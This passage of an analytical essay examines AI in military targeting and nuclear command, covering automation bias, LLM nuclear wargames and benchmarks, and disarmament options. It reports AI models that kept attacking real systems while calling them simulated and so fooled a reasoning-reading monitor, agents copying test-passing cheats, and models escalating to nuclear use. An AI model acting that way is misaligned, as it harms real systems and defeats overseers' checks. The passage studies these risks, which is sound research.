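As of early December 2026, no government seems to have published an investigation that traces a military accident to a machine-learning component. The closest case is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which a UN mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published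 its own inquiry, and the role of AI was unresolved.

The underlying error seems to have been that military intelligence had not adequately updated its file after the site changed, as Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. The headline of the newsletter article that relays this, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), goes further than those findings. If the reports are right, Minab was closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident, because an outdated file leads to a wrong target in a foreseeable way. A person may well have made the final decision, as the retired general David Petraeus believes, but that would have been a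 weak check if the person relied on the same file.

In the same war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that most observers blamed a Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Neither account establishes that machine learning was involved. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames the coalition forces' unconnected pictures of the airspace. The Defense Science Board had found much the same weakness after 2003.

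Little evidence so far also suggests that AI makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. But harm also depends on how often and where a military strikes, so this finding doesn't show that the software caused any deaths.

After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software might have caught the mistake at Minab, but probably only if it compared each target file with recent images instead of rereading the old files.

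## Experiments with AI models and with the people who rely on them

Accident reports cover only cases that ended badly, and hardly any involve machine learning. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence, because researchers can give hundreds of people or AI models the same problem and change one condition at a time. The main recent studies used pictures of aircraft, imaginary crises and programming exercises. None tested software from a nuclear command system, so they can reveal tendencies that might cause trouble there, but not how often that would happen.

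### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. In May 2025 the cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice pictures, each cadet did ten rounds:

1. The cadet saw an aircraft, often partly hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to identify it.
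2. A teammate recommended an answer. The cadet read that this teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either thoroughly tested or still in testing.
3. The cadet kept the first answer or changed it.

In some rounds the AI gave no recommendation. In the others, the researchers randomly varied whether its recommendation was right. They counted a change of answer as automation bias if the AI's advice was wrong and the cadet could have seen that from the picture.

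Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The cadets changed 14 percent of their answers after receiving advice, and the civilians changed 23 percent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Neither factor made a clear difference among the civilians. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and they think military education may be the reason.

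The cadets may have resisted bad advice better than the civilians simply because they could recognize the aircraft, whatever they thought of AI. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice. If skill explains the difference, officers in nuclear command would best resist bad recommendations by staying practiced at reading the raw data.

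The experiment may also understate the problem for early warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more errors of this kind with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A duty officer might have worked for years with a classifier that had never been wrong about anything important, far longer than the few minutes the cadets spent with their adviser.

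Knowing a little about AI may not help much. In the full survey of 9,000 people, reliance on the software varied with knowledge in a pattern that Kahn and colleagues compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 passed a two-question quiz about AI, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. A short briefing might therefore raise officers' confidence more than it improves their judgment, though the study did not test this.

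People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject software that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, because its crew disregarded correct data from Aegis.

### Threats that nobody can call off

A government that wants to frighten an opponent may tighten coupling on purpose. Strategists often compare nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether giving a computer control of a nuclear launch would work the same way.

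The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Russia's leaders keep control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO missile or strike aircraft. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, including, in the AI version, that the automatic system was switched on.

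Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times in Britain. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| Participants | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervened | Support for intervening | Expected chance of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
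| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The first group read that a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence for the later groups, which made the two versions more alike and an effect harder to detect. In the first group, 20 percent strongly opposed intervening after the automated threat, compared with 11 percent after the ordinary one. Many participants were unmoved, and 42 to 47 percent supported intervening, depending on the version.

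The politicians' answers are puzzling because they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet were less willing to intervene against the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the other side, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. A simpler possibility is that the politicians noticed what the researchers were comparing, since each of them read both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that defends this design.

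In their August 2026 article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The politicians, whose views matter most in a crisis, were more willing to back down but did not find automated threats more credible. The paper itself says, more cautiously, that the credibility result somewhat limits the incentive to automate.

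The scenario also removes an important doubt, since a real government might not know whether the automatic system was on or even existed. Russia might get some of the benefit of such a system by bluffing, which would be much safer than having one.

If a government did build the machine, nobody could stop a launch that began with a false alarm. The public participants recognized some of this danger, since they thought an accident was more likely. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident may persuade the other side to back down. That would give the government little reason to make the system look safe. The researchers had also expected the automated threat to increase British support for military spending, to Russia's disadvantage, but they found no significant increase. Support may already have been too high to rise much.

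Perrow's critics mostly assume that an organization wants to prevent accidents and ask whether it can. These experiments give modest evidence that a government might deliberately accept a higher risk of an accident, though they don't show that any leader would.

### How AI models play a nuclear crisis

Other researchers have studied the advice itself by putting language models in the place of national leaders. Language models are AI systems that learn to write and reason from huge amounts of text. In wargames from 2024, several models escalated readily, and in one comparison they were more aggressive than human experts. Companies have since replaced those models several times.

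Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. Assess the situation and the opponent.
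2. Predict the opponent's next move.
3. Announce an intention.
4. Choose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

Neither side saw the other's choice until both had acted. The models picked from 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the games it played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
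|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, anything from an alert to a strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

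Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In scenarios without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. In scenarios that ended on a fixed turn, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem cautious.

That result should worry any government that relies on launch on warning. But in Payne's games, a losing position became final at the deadline, whereas a president facing a launch deadline may not even know whether an attack is happening. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

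Payne also programmed accidents into the game. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning out one to three steps more violent than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the choice knew it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. They caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Because an accident could add at most three steps, it could lead to all-out war only when a model had already escalated close to that level. The games show how a small mistake can be disastrous after such escalation, but not how likely the mistake is, because Payne set the accident rate.

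The overall level of violence is harder to interpret, because the rules rewarded it. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical instructions, so the setting did not determine their choices. This is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would use nuclear weapons so often if escalating were not a way to win.

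### The same question asked five times

A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), removed the scoring. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises. Eight American and Chinese models responded to every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

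These models were much more restrained. Each recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per decision. His games averaged about 31 decisions, including both sides. If every decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one nuclear use. A model that looks safe on a single question may be less safe when officers consult it dozens of times in a crisis. But 47 percent is only about half the rate Payne observed, and 2 percent is above the rate for any model in the benchmark, so the rules of the game, the different models or both probably account for much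 of the rest.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on how the question was worded. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Averaged over all the models, the rate of choosing nuclear threats or use was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. That gap may partly reflect real differences in policy and partly North Korea's reputation. The influence of reputation would be a problem if a government used such a model to predict how North Korea would behave.

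The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which is the least reassuring result for decision support. Each model got each question five times, with the possible answers in a different order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something non-nuclear at least once. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42 percent.

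A commander who asked only once could not see this disagreement. Asking several times would reveal it, but a commander may not have time for that after a warning. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, though still rarely.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what advisers do, such as asking for more information or proposing a private message to the other side. Jensen and colleagues also have no answers from human experts for comparison, so their study can't show whether people would have been more restrained or more consistent.

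Simple changes to instructions and settings may make models less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested such changes in a 14-day wargame, and the researchers thought more changes of this kind would be worth trying. They used one small model without safety training, which they expected to escalate more than the models most people use, so the results need checking on other models.

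It is less clear whether newer models are safer in this respect. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran the same test on an older and a newer version of the same model, and by December 2026 the companies had released successors to most of the models tested. The most cautious interpretation is that escalation depends on the particular model and setup, so a military would have to test the exact system it planned to use.

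### Taking reality for an exercise

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In 1979 NORAD's officers had faced the reverse problem, when an exercise looked like an attack.

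In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognize a real system. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

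One safeguard would have failed for the same reason. Anthropic has monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning afterward and looks for sabotage or recklessness. When the company tried it on this incident, it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real and missed the problem. The software was meant to check the model but relied on the model's own account, much as the admiral had relied on the captain's report before the Vincennes fired. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

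Another model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete copy, but it later realized its mistake and ended the attack. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model usually kept going, so the good outcome may have been luck. Historians can't replay the night of September 1983 in this way to learn how often an officer in Petrov's position would have doubted the warning.

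These incidents were rare. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no others as serious. In a simulation of the worst incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the original model. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do in a real one. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. That supports Leveson's view that a simple barrier can prevent accidents whose details nobody has foreseen.

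A program that filters radar tracks is very different from a general-purpose model ordered to attack a computer, so the incidents are relevant mainly because nuclear command also depends on exercises and simulations. Anthropic had never tested its models in situations where some signs pointed to a simulation and others to reality. Anyone putting a learned component into an early-warning system would have good reason to run that test.

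### When one agent copies another

All the incidents at Anthropic involved models working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, using about 20,000 AI agents, on what happens when agents can see each other's work. Agents are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several automatic tests. One test was faulty, and correct code would fail it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

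When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Adding one sentence to the setup, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, also led to more cheating. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated while working alone with no example to copy.

This matters for any system that counts agreement as confirmation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose three agents each act wrongly 7 percent of the time.

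- If they work *separately*, all three do wrong together in 0.07³, or about 0.03 percent of cases.
- If they work *in sequence*, and each of the later two copies an accepted cheat 94 percent of the time, the figure is at least 0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 6 percent.

Agreement among the three would then be about 180 times more likely to be a shared mistake. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this, because the danger comes from their connection. This is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, although his examples mostly involve equipment failures and here the agents broke a rule.

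Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, which was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents learned from the record how to cheat as well as what was allowed. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

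Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared. In the large networks, nobody cheated on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. A warning worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

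Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A missile-warning program has no such test to cheat on, and it might have no access to other programs' work. The results are most relevant to systems in which several language models summarize intelligence and read each other's summaries. Even in those systems, copying a forbidden shortcut differs from copying a mistaken judgment about a missile, and only tests of the connected system could show whether its parts would repeat each other's errors.

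## Giving up the weapons, slowing the system, or keeping AI out

Perrow put nuclear weapons in the "abandon" region of his policy chart largely because he thought society would lose little by giving them up. Supporters of nuclear deterrence believe the weapons have kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945. If they are right, abandoning the weapons could lead to a war that kills millions, even if Perrow was right about accidents.

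### Do nuclear weapons prevent war?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended nuclear weapons more boldly than most. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Scott Sagan that first appeared as a book in 1995, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can see what nuclear weapons would do to a country, so leaders don't need to be clever to work out the cost of a nuclear war.
2. Because the cost is so high, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to stop an attack.
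3. A country whose nuclear forces could survive an attack is therefore safe from a major war, whoever leads its rivals.

Waltz concluded that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero", and welcomed the gradual spread of the weapons to more countries. He thought Western fears about new nuclear states reflected old imperial prejudices.

The main evidence for this view is that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, despite decades of hostility and several crises. But a long peace can have other causes, and it can end. Europe was relatively peaceful for a century after Napoleon, longer than the time since 1945, and Borrie points out that this would have led an observer before 1914 to think that severely destructive wars were over.

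Nuclear-armed countries have also fought each other on a smaller scale. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Waltz's supporters can say that fear of nuclear war helped end the fighting quickly, but a false alarm would be most dangerous during this kind of fighting.

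### Sagan's reply

Waltz's argument requires three things of nuclear-armed countries, and Sagan doubts that their military organizations will reliably provide any of them.

- *No preventive war.* A country must not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons. Waltz thought such attacks unlikely, because the attacker would have to keep repeating them or occupy the country. Sagan replies that officers are more inclined than civilians to strike early. Their training emphasizes military victory and the offensive, and they tend to leave the postwar world to politicians.
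- *Forces that can survive an attack.* Waltz expected governments to build such forces because it is plainly in their interest. Sagan answers that military organizations follow routines and protect their own budgets and independence, so they may neglect what the country needs.
- *No accidental or unauthorized use.* Sagan's evidence comes mostly from the American near misses. He expects poorer countries to do worse because they have less money for safeguards, while Waltz replied that they also have far fewer weapons to look after.

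In support, Sagan cites Perrow's observation that conflict between departments is normal in organizations, whether between sales and production in a company or between doctors and administrators in a hospital. Sagan thinks the same is true of armed forces, so a country's nuclear policy may not be what a single rational leader would choose.

Waltz could be right about the wars that leaders choose and Sagan about the ones they start by mistake. Deterrence works because leaders fear retaliation. A president who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air expects to suffer the damage anyway, so that fear may no longer deter him. The threat of retaliation therefore protects much less against a false alarm than against a deliberate attack.

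### Putting a price on abandonment

Perrow's verdict can hold even if the cost of alternatives is high, as long as it is lower than the harm from the accidents that disarmament would prevent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an accidental nuclear war would kill 500 million people and a very large conventional war would kill 50 million. Disarmament then saves lives on average if, for every percentage point it takes off the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war, it adds less than ten points to the yearly chance of a very large conventional war.

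There were two world wars in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945, or about 1.5 per hundred years. If nuclear weapons are the only reason there hasn't been a third, giving them up would add about 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a war. Disarmament would leave the total expected harm unchanged if the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war were now 0.15 percent.

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the chance that a false alarm would cause a war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 percent, six times the break-even figure, but their range began at 0.02 percent, well below break-even. So a reader could accept everything Waltz says about deterrence and still favor disarmament, while someone who thinks leaders would almost never act on a false warning could oppose it. The calculation leaves out deliberate nuclear war, which disarmament would make less likely, and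 the chance that countries would rearm.

Perrow was therefore wrong to treat the low cost of alternatives as fairly obvious. His conclusion could still be correct, but only if the risk of accidents is high enough, and his theory can't be used to estimate that risk.

### Getting nine countries to zero

Perrow himself thought that disarmament by one country alone would be risky. If all nine nuclear-armed countries were to give up their weapons together, they would have to:

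1. agree on an order for the reductions, so that nobody gained a dangerous lead on the way down;
2. declare every warhead and all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that could make new ones;
3. let inspectors check the declarations and watch the dismantling;
4. keep inspecting indefinitely, including at civilian nuclear plants;
5. decide in advance what to do if somebody cheated.

The second step may be the hardest. The economist Lloyd Dumas, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus after the attacks of September 2001, cites a 1996 US Department of Energy report on the country's plutonium records. Their margin of error had averaged 0.8 percent since the late 1960s, or 1,600 pounds for every 100 tons. In total, that was enough to hide the loss of material for more than 100 bombs. If the United States could not account for its own plutonium more precisely, foreign inspectors would struggle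 to prove that a country had kept none.

Dumas nevertheless favors eliminating nuclear weapons completely, through strictly verified cuts. His reason is close to Perrow's but simpler. People are fallible, and between 1975 and 1990 the American military permanently removed more than 66,000 people from nuclear duty as unreliable. Dumas adds that computers can't solve the problem because fallible people design, build and program them. This is a good argument that some risk will always remain, but he says little about the risks of a world where countries have disarmed but still know how to build the bomb.

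In a disarmed world, a crisis could start a race to rearm. Each side would fear that the other had hidden a few warheads or would rebuild first, and the winner would have a brief monopoly. Engineers would assemble weapons in a hurry, perhaps without the safety devices that took decades to develop, and new crews would work with improvised command systems. In Perrow's terms, disarmament would loosen the system in peacetime but might leave it very tightly coupled in a crisis. On the invented figures above, with an accident risk of 0.9 percent today, disarmament would stop saving lives if the annual probability of rearmament leading to nuclear war exceeded 0.75 percent.

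Supporters of elimination can reply that the ability to rearm would deter cheating, since a country that broke the agreement would soon face rebuilt arsenals in other countries. A race to rearm that took weeks would also leave more time for diplomacy than an attack warning that gives leaders only minutes. Whether that is enough depends largely on how fast countries could rebuild and how well inspectors could detect it.

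Sagan rejected eliminating nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* because countries could secretly rearm, and he thought an unreliable ban might be more dangerous than the existing arsenals. He preferred to modernize command systems and discourage more countries from acquiring the weapons. But these two aims may conflict. When the major powers spend heavily on their arsenals, they signal that they intend to keep them, even though the nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to pursue disarmament. Other countries may then see less reason not to acquire nuclear weapons. If more of them do, there will be more crises between nuclear powers, and an accident during one of those crises could eventually start a major war.

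This objection applies much more to new missiles than to better safety devices, because a lock on an old warhead gives other countries little reason to think its owner means to keep it forever. The objection is also hard to test, since governments usually have several reasons for wanting the bomb, the most important being a neighbor's weapons.

The same reasoning, taken further, leads to world government, because only an authority above the nuclear powers could reliably stop them from rearming. By Perrow's standards, that would be an extraordinarily expensive alternative. The authority would also be a large organization with its own routines and internal conflicts, and if it kept nuclear weapons to enforce the ban, it could have accidents too.

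Elimination is a distant prospect in any case. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House reports that France announced a larger arsenal the next month and that this year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

### Fewer weapons

Governments could also keep some nuclear weapons and change the features that make them dangerous. The simplest change is to have fewer weapons. Crews would then have fewer warheads to move, guard and repair, which would reduce the chances of an accident like those at Goldsboro and Damascus. A smaller arsenal would also limit the damage a mistaken launch could do, although a few dozen warheads aimed at cities could still kill millions.

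Sagan ends his side of the debate with Waltz by recommending that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newer nuclear states. The two countries would keep very small arsenals, store warheads apart from missiles and put civilian organizations in charge of them. This would reduce the number of weapons and slow their use.

The main drawback of a small arsenal is that an enemy might destroy all of it. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others.

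| Weapons before the attack | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | Practically zero |
| 20 | 1 | 36% |

Waltz would say that a 64 percent chance of retaliation is more than enough to deter an attacker. The state with the 20 weapons may still feel unsafe and plan to launch them on warning. Cuts could then make nuclear command more tightly coupled, unless the remaining weapons are hard to find.

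AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that software for tracking other countries' nuclear forces could set off an arms race if governments stopped trusting their ability to retaliate. The Arms Control Association also fears that such software could tempt governments to strike first in a crisis. If better tracking raised an attacker's chance of destroying each of 20 weapons from 95 to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all of them would rise from 36 to 82 percent. Tracking software could have these effects even if no country had put AI into its own nuclear command.

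### More time

A government can slow its nuclear forces in two ways. It can end launch on warning by changing its plans so that nobody expects a decision before incoming warheads land. Or it can take missiles off alert, for instance by storing the warheads separately, so that a launch takes hours or days to prepare. Ending launch on warning needs no new equipment, but a president could reverse it in minutes and other countries couldn't verify it. Taking missiles off alert is easier for other countries to see and harder to undo.

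Launch under attack is an intermediate step. According to Barrett in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, it requires more evidence than launch on warning, from more independent sensors, before the government considers firing. This lowers the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time for the decision.

Waiting has a great advantage over any improvement in the sensors, because it eventually reveals a false alarm. If no warheads have landed about 30 minutes after an apparent launch from Russia, the alarm was false, whatever set it off.

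Barrett describes a hypothetical case that would be hard to plan for. Russia has lost some of its warning satellites, and only one of those left can see the missile fields of the northern United States. It detects flares there that might be missile launches or fires at oil and gas facilities. Then orbital debris destroys the satellite, and its operators wonder whether someone sabotaged it. They would have to interpret the flares and the loss of the satellite within minutes if Russia planned to launch on warning, but they could misread both without causing harm if it planned to wait.

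The strongest argument against waiting is that a country might lose its forces, its leaders or both in a first strike. Barrett reports that some Russian analysts prefer launch on warning because they doubt that enough Russian weapons would survive. An enemy who shared this doubt might be more tempted to attack. The argument is weaker for the United States because its submarines at sea would probably survive, but the country would still need working communications with them after an attack.

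Another problem with taking missiles off alert is that a government might want to put the warheads back in a crisis, and its rival could mistake this for preparation for an attack. The two sides might then race to be ready, much as disarmed countries might race to rearm. Storing the warheads far from the missiles would slow the race but would also make the trucks carrying them easier to attack.

Slower forces would not prevent every accident. Borrie thinks a nuclear explosion is possible even when weapons are off high alert, because people still have to store, move and maintain them. Competition in AI could also push governments to speed their forces up. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, warns that a country afraid of falling behind might automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning.

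### No AI in warning or decisions

A narrower reform would keep the weapons and their deadlines but exclude learned components from early warning and decision support. Militaries could still use them elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, as long as people keep control of critical decisions. Such a rule would address most of Leveson's concern about components that engineers can't fully check, although she would allow no AI in nuclear command.

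The Nuclear Threat Initiative's report *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a much smaller exclusion, advising against using AI to launch retaliation automatically. This exclusion is easier to define and gives up very little, but it would not cover software whose output persuades a president to launch.

The wider rule could make warning worse. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI could give leaders extra minutes by processing sensor data faster, and leaders would lose those minutes under the rule. The loss would matter most to a country that launches on warning, but such a country is also the most likely to set an earlier deadline. If it gave up launch on warning first, it would need the faster software less and could use it more safely.

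It would also be hard to define which functions AI should be kept out of. Shanahan (2026), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, distinguishes command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. A rule that barred AI only from exercising authority would still allow it in the equipment, and even a rule that covered the equipment could miss the conventional intelligence software that he worries about.

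A government could partly solve this by labeling each report with the machine-learning components that had processed it. When judging a warning, duty officers could then set aside the reports that had passed through such components, or at least avoid counting two outputs of the same model as independent evidence. Keeping these records across many connected systems would be difficult and would add some complexity.

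Keeping AI out of nuclear command also can't make the present system safer. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened without machine learning, and the same kinds of fault could happen again under even the strictest ban.

The table compares the options, with the other features of the system held the same in each case. Its entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| Option | Complexity | Coupling | Possible harm | Cost |
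|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating the weapons | Much lower, apart from the inspections | Much looser, but tight if countries race to rearm | Much lower while the ban holds | Possibly more large conventional wars |
| Smaller arsenals | Lower | Little change, or tighter if owners fear a first strike | Lower | Less confidence in retaliation |
| Ending launch on warning | Little change | Much looser | Little change | Missiles in silos may be lost |
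| Taking missiles off alert | Slightly higher, because crews must reunite warheads and missiles | Much looser, except during a race to restore readiness | Little change | Slower retaliation and more targets on the road |
| Excluding AI from warning and decisions | Lower than with AI, but no lower than without it | Depends on whether AI would have added time or removed it | Little change | Possibly slower or less accurate warning |

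Ending launch on warning seems to offer the greatest reduction in the danger of war by false alarm for what a country gives up, at least if it has submarines that would survive an attack. It helps against faults in both old and new equipment, and it doesn't depend on other governments doing the same. It does almost nothing to prevent accidents with the weapons themselves; smaller arsenals and better safety devices are more useful for that.

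### Fail-safe reviews

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on all nuclear-armed countries to conduct fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are periodic, independent examinations of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to find ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. All three assumptions may fail with AI. She adds that the people building advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

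Fail-safe measures include coded locks on weapons, switches that prevent detonation and the rule that no one can launch a weapon alone. As NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* points out, a country can review its own system without negotiating with anyone. This matters when arms control talks are going badly.

Only the United States is known to have carried out such reviews. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, describes two:

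- *1990 to 1992.* An independent commission examined whether nuclear command could prevent unauthorized use and still carry out genuine orders. At least one change followed, when the Navy added coded locks to its submarine missiles in the late 1990s.
- *2022 to 2024.* Congress ordered a second review because of new threats from cyberattacks, in space and in information warfare. The government has said nothing in public about the findings.

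Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results of the second review. NTI, which had worked with Congress to start the review, says Congress has heard them. NTI is probably right, but the public still can't tell whether anything changed.

Other countries reveal even less. France sets out its controls in its defense code, which separates the people who secure the weapons from those who would use them. The government also reports to parliament. Britain has a group that monitors weaknesses in its nuclear deterrent, but Berghofer found only one recent occasion when the subject came up in Parliament.

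The reviews could be combined with the international agreements on human control that Arms Control Today called for in November 2026. Two months earlier, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had made more specific proposals in an editorial. Military officials would report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and how they address its risks, and independent auditors would check their practices. Kimball also wants governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Changing those plans would help even if the auditors missed something.

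### What Perrow would say about reviews

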